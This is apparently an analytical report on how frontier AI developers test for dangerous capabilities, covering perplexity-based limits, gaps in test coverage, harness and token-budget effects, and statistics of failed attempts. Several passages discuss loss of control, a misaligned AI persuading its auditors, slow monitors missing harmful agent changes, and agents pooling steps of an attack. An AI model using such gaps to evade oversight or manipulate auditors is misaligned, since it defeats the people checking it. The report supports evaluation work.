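Here p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token, based on the tokens before it, and Σ adds up the logarithms for the whole text. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The product of these is 0.1. The perplexity is the cube root of 1/0.1, or about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

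OpenAI reports the logarithm of this number, which would be 0.77 in the example. On its main test text, OpenAI's internal codebase, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki associates scores below 0.8 with major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. A model at about 0.76 began producing what he calls groundbreaking answers to open mathematical problems. He expects more new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks developers may not be testing for them.

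That uncertainty is Pachocki's best argument for a general measure. A developer can only test for the dangers it has thought of, whereas a fall in perplexity could be a sign that a model has changed in ways nobody has examined. He also argues that benchmarks keep becoming too easy, while perplexity has remained informative since GPT-2. But a developer cannot use perplexity to predict which abilities will appear at which score. Pachocki himself says nobody could have predicted this for the abilities that have already emerged.

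He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements. They would commit not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models and to have outsiders or colleagues look for flaws in the safety cases before anyone first uses the models. This is urgent partly because AI could soon help find better methods of pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. He thinks a rush of such discoveries is conceivable as early as 2027.

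OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, expanded on this on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They set out two principles:

- There should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits can evolve as safety methods improve and as human abilities grow. Altman and Brockman want limits even for a perfectly aligned AI, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.
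- Before passing each successive capability threshold, developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards.

Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ" and would use it alongside other evaluations. For the first threshold, the main criterion would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. They chose it because models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. They say shared standards would also have to suit different technical approaches, leave little room for misuse by third parties and apply consistently, though they accept that interpreting them will require some judgement. They argue that without common rules, a careful developer falls behind its competitors, and cite what OpenAI lost by pausing work on its most capable models in September.

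Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify what would happen to a developer that exceeded the limit.

### What perplexity misses

Pachocki acknowledges four problems. Developers use different test texts and training data, so their perplexity scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. It leaves out improvements made after pretraining, most notably chain-of-thought reasoning, which greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. And nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that limit, small improvements in perplexity could mean large increases in ability.

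Developers divide text into tokens differently, which makes comparisons harder still. Imagine a 1,000-byte text that one developer's software splits into 250 tokens and another's into 200. If both models gave the text the same probability, their log-perplexities could be 0.80 and 1.00, a gap as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the OpenAI models that score just below 0.8. Dividing the total log loss by bytes instead of tokens gives the same result for both, about 0.29 bits per byte. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested this measure for future comparisons.

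Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models because it had access to OpenAI's test text and split text into tokens the same way. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Two companies can therefore compare scores if they cooperate, but other developers don't have OpenAI's internal code. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned whether the shape of the curve for OpenAI's own models is partly an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts that it is but considers it possible.

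Gains from longer reasoning are a more fundamental problem. thezvi points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of the progress in that period came after pretraining. Yet on Ho and colleagues' scale, GPT-5 was already 1.05 units above GPT-4, which corresponds to tasks about 48 times as long. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated the models from those years as nearly equal. OpenAI's proposal therefore depends heavily on its "other evaluations", especially for cyberattacks, where a model can use long reasoning to plan and carry out many steps.

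### The missing measurements

Researchers could measure how often rankings are misleading by running the same dangerous-capability evaluations on about 50 models from several developers, all released within a year of one another. They would remove refusals, put equal effort into eliciting each model's capabilities, and publish the results by domain beside each model's index score. They could then count the pairs in which the lower-ranked model scored higher on the dangerous-capability evaluations.

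A smaller study would leave too much uncertainty. With 12 models and an observed correlation of 0.9, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.67 to 0.97. For two models half a standard deviation apart, the chance of a reversal could be from 7 to 37 per cent. With 50 models, the interval would narrow to between 0.83 and 0.94. This narrower interval assumes the models are independent, so 50 variants of a few base models would not be enough.

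The study should test models before and after specialised training in biology or security. The results would show how far someone can raise a dangerous capability without changing the general score. For biology, researchers would also need to compare novices using a higher-ranked model with novices using a lower-ranked one.

If reversals were rare and small even after specialised training, a developer could reasonably use one ranking to decide which models need full testing. If a fifth of closely ranked pairs reversed by a meaningful amount, the developer would have to test each model separately in every dangerous domain.

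## Do the tests cover the ways a model could cause harm?

A model could score low on separate tests for every dangerous domain on a developer's list and still cause serious harm, either outside those domains or in a way that the tests for one of them didn't cover.

### Four levels of coverage

Tests can be incomplete at four levels: the risks a developer considers, the pathways it examines within each risk, the capabilities it tests on each pathway, and the version and setting of the model it tests. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compared the published tests of eight companies in November 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine. Between them they contain a gap at every level:

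- **Risks.** xAI published no results on automated AI research for Grok 4.1.
- **Pathways.** Anthropic treats chemical and biological weapons as one domain, but it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 only on biology. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, two chemists joined nine biologists in probing the model, though the other tests listed in this domain were all biological.
- **Capabilities.** xAI gave Grok 4 only the text questions from a virology test that also uses images. A novice with a failed experiment might well want to show the model a photograph.
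- **Version and setting.** Google modified Gemini 3.1 Pro after its final round of safety tests, although it described the changes. Meta ran its sensitive chemistry and biology tests on Muse Spark without external tools, so the scores are a lower bound.

Small gaps at each of the four levels can leave a large gap overall. Suppose a developer considers risks that account for 90 per cent of the harm its model might do, and examines pathways that account for 90 per cent of the harm from those risks. If it also covers 90 per cent at each of the other two levels, its tests cover only about 66 per cent of the possible harm (0.9⁴).

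The EU Code deals mainly with the first level. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), developers must assess four named risks (weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control) and also look for others that could arise from the model's capabilities and likely uses. A developer that tests only for the four named risks meets the minimum for the first requirement but skips the second.

### What general benchmarks leave out

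In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the Code's list of concerns ordinary benchmarks cover. They reviewed the public documents of five large developers and chose five benchmarks those developers commonly reported, plus a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. An AI model then sorted all 194,955 questions by the capabilities and propensities each one tested, and a question could count under several headings.

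| What the questions test | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive | 642 |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |
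| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

Prandi and colleagues linked 844 questions, or 0.4 per cent, to loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or stop an AI system. Of these, 813 concerned misalignment, and most of those were philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. The other 31 concerned other possible causes of loss of control.

Only the 642 questions in the table, about a third of one per cent of the total, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive anyone. Although 88 per cent of all questions are linked to harmful manipulation, nearly all of these test whether a model makes things up or shows bias.

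The small counts are uncertain. Prandi and colleagues compared the AI model's sorting with experts' labels on 597 questions and found substantial agreement. However, the model found so few cyberattack questions that, at the same rate, a random sample of 597 would contain about 0.1 of them. The check therefore provides little evidence of how well the model recognises rare topics. Even if it missed nine in every ten cyberattack questions, there would be only about 310 among nearly 195,000 questions.

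A more important limitation is that the study left out specialised and confidential tests. It also excluded coding benchmarks, which have some bearing on cyberattacks and AI research. It therefore doesn't show that developers fail to test for these dangers, although it does show that scores on general benchmarks provide almost no direct evidence about loss of control.

More relevant public tests existed by September 2026. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) sorted 19 public benchmarks under the Code's four risks and ran 1,188 items from them on 18 models. They varied the wording and framing of each item and placed it in a simulated deployment with documents and a conversation history. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item, instead of its average, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. Testing each question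 in only one way can therefore miss behaviour that a small change of wording would reveal.

These benchmarks mostly measure how a model behaves, such as whether it complies with a harmful request. A model that never tries to escape monitoring in such a test might still be able to escape it. Emmerson and colleagues also acknowledge that coverage remains uneven across the four risks. In October 2026, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* still found mixed evidence for some of the properties that could lead to loss of control, and called for better evaluations.

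### What developers promise and what they report

Developers could fill these gaps by committing, in their safety frameworks, to look for new dangers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that combined the best practices of all 12 would have scored 54 per cent.

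Most of the companies scored near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks tended to start from fixed categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and to lack a process for finding risks outside those categories.

The scores measure written commitments, so a company that searches for new risks without promising to do so gets no credit. They also depend on a demanding standard that the researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit, took from earlier work by one of them. Several companies have rewritten their frameworks since. Even so, outsiders can't count on a company to search for new risks if it has never promised to.

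The Future of Life Institute found that, as of November 2025, five of the eight companies it reviewed had reported tests for biological or chemical risks, and the same five had reported tests for cyberattacks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported any for automated AI research. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had reported no tests in any of these areas. Companies may have run tests they didn't publish, but outsiders can't use those to judge their models.

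By the 2026 edition, Meta had started reporting on automated AI research and published much more detail on biology. The number of companies describing their biological or cyberattack tests was still five, now out of nine. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave no company a grade above C+ for risk assessment.

These omissions also weaken comparisons between models, such as Wallace and colleagues' comparison of gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. Someone else may test a model whose developer reports nothing, but the model's rank can't replace tests that nobody has run.

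### Persuasion, an ability that may not trigger a tier

A developer can also know that a model has a worrying ability but have no tier that covers it. Persuasion is the clearest example. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The researchers came mainly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models.

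In the experiments on political opinion, people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

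Compared with the control group, the debaters shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. Even after some of the debaters trained with the AI that had beaten them, the models still led by 4.1 points. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

The AI's advantage depended on writing faster and at greater length. The debaters took roughly 95 seconds to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. A messaging service could therefore reduce the danger by limiting long, rapid replies, although an AI could still hold thousands of conversations at once.

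Companies and regulators treat this ability very differently:

| | Treatment of persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|
| EU Code | One of the four risks that every signatory must assess |
| Google DeepMind | Included in its updated framework |
| Anthropic | Outside the four thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy |
| OpenAI | No rating for GPT-5.5, which it rated on biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement |
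| xAI | Tested on Grok 4, with no tier reported |

Developers have reasonable grounds for leaving persuasion out. The study measured changes of opinion after a median of 14 minutes of text chat, which is far from mass manipulation. Developers may also want to reserve their highest tiers for sudden, irreversible disasters. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a misaligned AI could use persuasion on the people who audit it. Persuasion would then be one of the capabilities that could lead to loss of control, even for a developer that doesn't count manipulation as a risk in its own right.

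### Internal use and groups of agents

Published tests usually cover the model that customers will get, but a developer's staff may use it before release to write code or run experiments. The Future of Life Institute limits its comparison of dangerous-capability tests to external releases because companies disclose too little about internal use. It recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before staff start using a model widely. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began during an internal evaluation.

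Some internal dangers come from the arrangements around a model. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues applied three methods from safety engineering to a typical AI company where coding agents change software and infrastructure. They found that slow monitoring can make an otherwise sound control useless. Suppose a monitor flags a harmful change after six hours, but the change takes effect after one (both figures are invented). Even a perfect measurement of the model's ability wouldn't reveal this problem. Day-to-day variation in how people work can also gradually weaken safeguards that were adequate at first.

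Testing one agent at a time can miss what many agents could do together. In an invented example, an attack has five steps and an agent has a 10 per cent chance of completing each:

- One agent working alone completes the attack once in 100,000 attempts (0.1⁵).
- If 100 agents each make one separate attempt, there is about a 0.1 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.
- If all 100 try each step and share any solution before moving on, the chance that the group completes all five steps is about 99.99 per cent ((1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰)⁵).

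The calculation assumes that the agents fail independently. Copies of the same model probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. But a developer that planned to run agents in groups would learn little about this risk from a single agent's failure.

### Searching for what is not on the list

No developer can prove that its list of dangers is complete, because it would have to show that nobody could think of another. Developers can still search for missing dangers and estimate how many they have missed.

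In open-ended testing, testers explore what a model can do without a fixed set of tasks. The Code says evaluations should include it. OpenAI ran an open-ended test in which GPT-5.5 looked for vulnerabilities in widely used, well-defended software, including browsers. Such a test can uncover new pathways to a cyberattack, but it won't uncover a new kind of risk because it only covers cybersecurity.

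If two teams search separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how many pathways both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 pathways and the other 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's pathways. If its 15 are also half of all pathways, there are about 30 in total. The teams found 25 between them, so about five remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if the teams share blind spots, as they might if they had similar training or took their instructions from the same developer.

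Incident reports can reveal dangers that no tester imagined, but they are least useful for a catastrophe that is not preceded by smaller incidents.

Outside evaluators bring different expertise, but they need enough access to use it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish between access to the model, information about it and time to test it. They propose three levels:

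- At the lowest, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers, but they get minimal information about it.
- At the middle level, they also get limited access to the model's internal workings and substantial information about it.
- At the highest, they can examine its internal workings fully, fine-tune it and see comprehensive information.

Evaluators with more access to a model are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. But more access also increases the risk that they leak trade secrets, reveal how to bypass safeguards or misuse a version that doesn't refuse requests. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, confidentiality agreements and other measures common elsewhere. Giving evaluators more time may be easier, yet Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

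The UK AI Security Institute has evaluated frontier models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that sustained outside testing is possible. But outsiders add most to coverage when they can choose what to look for. If a developer gives them a list of concerns, they may test those more thoroughly without finding any the developer missed.

### Whether a few severe pathways are enough

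Developers can reply that they don't need a complete list of pathways to harm. A few, such as a pandemic or an attack on critical infrastructure, could account for most of the expected harm, and testing for unlikely dangers takes time away from these. Within each pathway, developers can start with the easiest dangerous tasks, as Goemans and colleagues recommend.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends giving all general-purpose models inexpensive capability tests and reserving expensive safety tests mostly for those above a minimum level. But Vanschoren does not think weak general ability is enough to rule out danger. He would also check every model directly for signs of harmful manipulation or loss of control, and would test weaker models further if they were meant for sensitive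 uses.

The argument for concentrating on a few pathways is strongest before a developer adds safeguards. Suppose a model's expected harm is 100 units, 90 of them from the tested pathways, and the tests lead the developer to add safeguards that prevent 95 per cent of the harm on those pathways. That leaves 4.5 units on the tested pathways and 10 on the untested ones, which now account for 69 per cent of the remaining harm. Attackers might also switch to the untested pathways once the others became harder, which would raise that share further.

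The developer would also need evidence for the figure of 90 per cent, and it can't get that by testing only the pathways it already considers important. Testing the worst known dangers first is sensible, but the developer can justify stopping there only if a wider search suggests that the rest of the risk is small.

### What would count as adequate coverage

How much a developer has to test depends on what it claims. If it claims only that a model can't help a novice make a known pathogen, experts can review a fairly short list of pathways and say whether any important ones are missing. If it claims that the model is safe to release, it should do considerably more:

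- For each risk, publish the pathways and capabilities it tested, the versions and settings it used, and its reasons for leaving anything out.
- Have at least two outside teams search independently for missing dangers, with enough access and time to do so, and publish how far their findings overlap.
- Assess the model before staff use it widely, including in groups of agents if they will run it that way.
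- Update the list and repeat the relevant tests when an incident or a new study reveals a missing pathway.

The last of these works only if the developer can still restrict the model, so an open-weight release needs a more thorough search beforehand and a wider safety margin for whatever the search misses.

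## Does failing a test show that a capability is missing?

A model can fail a test that covers the right danger and still be able to do the harmful thing. This is called a false negative. It can happen because testers did too little to draw out the ability, because they stopped after too few attempts, or because someone later improves the software around the model without changing the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart argued in general terms that failure is weak evidence of inability. Testers have since measured some of these effects, which helps show how weak that evidence is.

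### The same model on two harnesses

Barnett and Thiergart give an early example from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 per cent of the benchmark's buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave it a new harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test. With that harness, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer with a threshold of 50 per cent would have ruled out the ability from the first result.

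Current models can be just as sensitive to the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. The games aren't dangerous, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra on them with two harnesses in September 2026. Its Standard harness leaves the model to decide which notes to carry forward. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores:

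| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the Provider Adapter harness. Those two runs used different reasoning settings, but when both harnesses used the high setting, the gap was wider, at 45 points. The Provider Adapter run at that setting also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $41,000 for the Standard run.

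ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same conditions. That makes it the better choice for ranking models, but not for ruling out an ability, because users may have access to better software. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared scores from different harnesses. They set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside 7.8 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness, on which Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent.

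### Improvements after the test

Sol scored low partly because of the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so Sol had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record of play passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings to match those in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI wanted a higher score, but ARC Prize's later runs with Astra showed an even larger effect from similar changes.

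A developer can correct a bad setting before release, but it can't test with tools that don't exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum warns that outsiders' techniques often improve rapidly after a model is released. An attacker might also combine a model that plans well but executes poorly with one that has the opposite strengths. Tested separately, both models could fail a task that they could complete together.

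### How success rises with computing budget

Testers also limit how many tokens a model may use on each attempt, mainly to control costs. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Irregular, a security company, studied the effect of raising that limit. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount. AISI gives the example of a hypothetical model whose success rate might rise from 5 per cent at 2 million tokens to 30 per cent at 50 million, which could be enough to cross a threshold.

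Many attackers could afford the larger budget. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60. According to *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget tenfold also required no particular technical skill from the operator, and it improved performance in simulated attacks by up to 59 per cent.

A low token limit is especially misleading for long tasks, which generally use more tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week's work, though individual tasks vary a lot. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete cyber tasks of about 2 hours with 80 per cent reliability. With 50 million, they could complete tasks of about 14 hours at the same reliability.

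More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
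| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The usual budget for software engineering was already high, which helps explain the small gain there. On HealthBench, even 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference.

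These results suggest that if a model's success rate is still rising when the tokens run out, its score is a lower bound on what it can do. All ten models that AISI tested on capture-the-flag challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. A low score that has levelled off is better evidence of inability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off in this way on one of AISI's simulated networks, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had probably reached the limit of its ability. But they caution that time limits, caps on the number of turns and poor handling of a long history can also make a score level off.

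### What a run of failures rules out

Even with the right harness and budget, a model may succeed only some of the time. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that remains plausible is the one at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. Statisticians call it the one-sided 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

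A model that fails a task in all ten attempts could still have a success rate of up to 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to lower that limit to 1 per cent.

A low success rate can still be dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying. If a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time, ten test attempts will all fail about 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10), but an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95^50). The table gives the upper bound on the success rate after different numbers of failed tests, and an attacker's chance of at least one success in 50 attempts if the true rate were at that bound.

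| Failed test attempts, no successes | Upper bound on success per attempt | Attacker's chance of success in 50 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% | 10% |

A tester who makes only as many attempts as the attacker can never bring the last figure below 95 per cent. To get it down to 10 per cent, the tester needs about 28 times as many attempts as the attacker. At $10 a run, 1,500 attempts at one task would cost $15,000, and repeating this for all 71 capture-the-flag tasks in McFadyen and colleagues' study would cost over $1 million. Testers might reasonably spend $15,000 per task on a few critical tasks, but few would do so for a whole suite.

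Repeated attempts help an attacker only if the attacker loses little by failing and can easily recognise success. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models submit further answers raised their success rate by 25 points when testers told them whether each answer was right. Without that feedback the gain was 9 points, even though the researchers counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was correct. Hackers searching public code can often meet both conditions, unlike intruders trying to stay hidden on a live network. In biology, each attempt could take weeks and use up materials, so making 50 attempts is much harder.

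### AISI's network range

AISI's hardest cyber tests show how much uncertainty remains after a small number of runs. One of them, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview finished the test in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. No earlier model had finished it.

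Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can do the task, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. If the true rate were 30 per cent and AISI had made only five attempts, there would have been about a 17 per cent chance that all five failed.

Claude Opus 4.6 finished none of its 10 attempts. The upper bound on its success rate is 26 per cent, so its interval overlaps with the one for Mythos Preview. If the two models had been equally likely to finish, and three of their 20 combined attempts had succeeded, Mythos Preview would have had all three successes about one time in ten. The number of completed runs is therefore weak evidence that Mythos Preview was better.

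Partial progress is more informative than a pass-or-fail result. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps and Opus 4.6 an average of 16. A skilled model can still fail a long attack, because one failed step may end it. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of completing each of 32 independent steps, it would finish only 3 per cent of the time, and ten attempts would all fail about 70 per cent of the time. Raising its chance on each step to 98 per cent would bring the completion rate to 52 per cent. A developer that reported only "0 out of 10" would not show how close the model was to succeeding.

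Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment. AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary computer systems. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The model had changed but kept its name, so the earlier failure would have been a poor basis for releasing the newer version.

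### What the bounds assume

The formula assumes that each attempt has the same chance of success and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. It also applies only to the conditions of the test, so *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as a property of a model together with its harness, budget, tools and information. If a model fails 300 times with a harness that discards its reasoning, the formula gives an upper limit of 1 per cent on its success rate with that harness, but its success rate with a better harness could be higher.

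Repeated attempts at one task, such as ten runs on the same simulated network, also can't substitute for a range of tasks. Suppose a model fails 30 different tasks ten times each, for 300 failures in all. The 1 per cent bound applies only to its average success rate on those 30 tasks. A tester who wants to estimate what share of similar tasks the model could do has 30 independent examples, not 300. Even if it were certain that the model couldn't do any of the 30, the upper bound on that share would be about 10 per cent.

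The 10 per cent bound also requires the 30 tasks to be a random sample of all the tasks that matter, which test tasks rarely are. The choice of tasks can greatly change the result. In a note on the limits of its time horizon, METR (2026) reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer visually than for software tasks, partly because models see poorly. A model that repeatedly fails to click the right button could still be good at hacking from a command line.

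### When a test runs out of hard tasks

A test becomes saturated when its tasks are too easy for the strongest models, which then fail too rarely to show where their ability ends.

METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon by fitting a curve to its successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. This requires tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Early in 2026, METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take people at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. But according to The Decoder, only five take 16 hours or longer. Claude Mythos Preview reached that range in May, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

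A simple version of the curve shows why five tasks are too few:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + t/h)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and h is the model's horizon. On five tasks of 16 hours each, a model with a horizon of 32 hours should succeed on 3.3 on average, and one with a horizon of 64 hours on 4. One lucky or unlucky run could therefore hide a doubling of the horizon. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives it as 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. The choice of statistical method also matters more for recent models. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, their estimated horizons fell by up to 20 per cent, while those of earlier models changed less.

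Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, the test can't rule out abilities beyond its hardest tasks, though it can still show that a weaker model falls short. If a developer's threshold were the ability to do a week's work unaided, and the longest task took two days, a model that passed every task might be just short of the threshold or far beyond it.

Similarly, AISI's suite of narrow cyber tasks includes only six that take 8 hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this low limit because success rates without it are too high to calculate a horizon. The limit helps track progress from one model to the next, but the failures it causes are poor evidence that a model would be safe with a larger token budget.

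The obvious solution is to write harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's next set of measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of them, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Such tasks are hard enough that strong models can fail again. But people have to judge the results, and METR had to estimate how long the longest tasks would take a person.

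### Margins, fine-tuning and stated effort

Developers can leave a safety margin to allow for false negatives, and the Frontier Model Forum also suggests treating a test result as valid for a limited time. It is hard to decide how large the margin should be. In AISI's measurements, giving the leading models 20 times as many tokens lengthened their cyber horizon about sevenfold. If the danger began at 10-hour tasks, a developer that tested only with the smaller token budget would have to act when the measured horizon reached about 1.4 hours.

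A margin wide enough to cover every past jump in scores would be impractical. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose 14-fold with a new harness, so a developer with a threshold of 50 per cent would have had to treat 3.5 per cent as a warning. Many harmless models would also reach that score. Testing with a better harness reduces the uncertainty and is more practical than widening the margin, but developers still need some margin for future harnesses. A margin doesn't help when a test is saturated, because there is no reliable score to apply it to.

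Fine-tuning a model for the dangerous task, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss, is a more direct way to look for a hidden ability. But someone with better data might still succeed where the testers failed, and fine-tuning doesn't help if a token limit ends each attempt too soon. So developers also need to test the fine-tuned model with a strong harness and a large token budget.

Fine-tuning can also overstate how dangerous a model would be when people can only use the released version. If a few hundred examples are enough to produce the ability, the model probably had most of it already, and a clever user might find another way to bring it out. If it takes a long and expensive training run, the trainers may have taught the model something new. Others can distinguish between these cases if the developer reports the amount of training.

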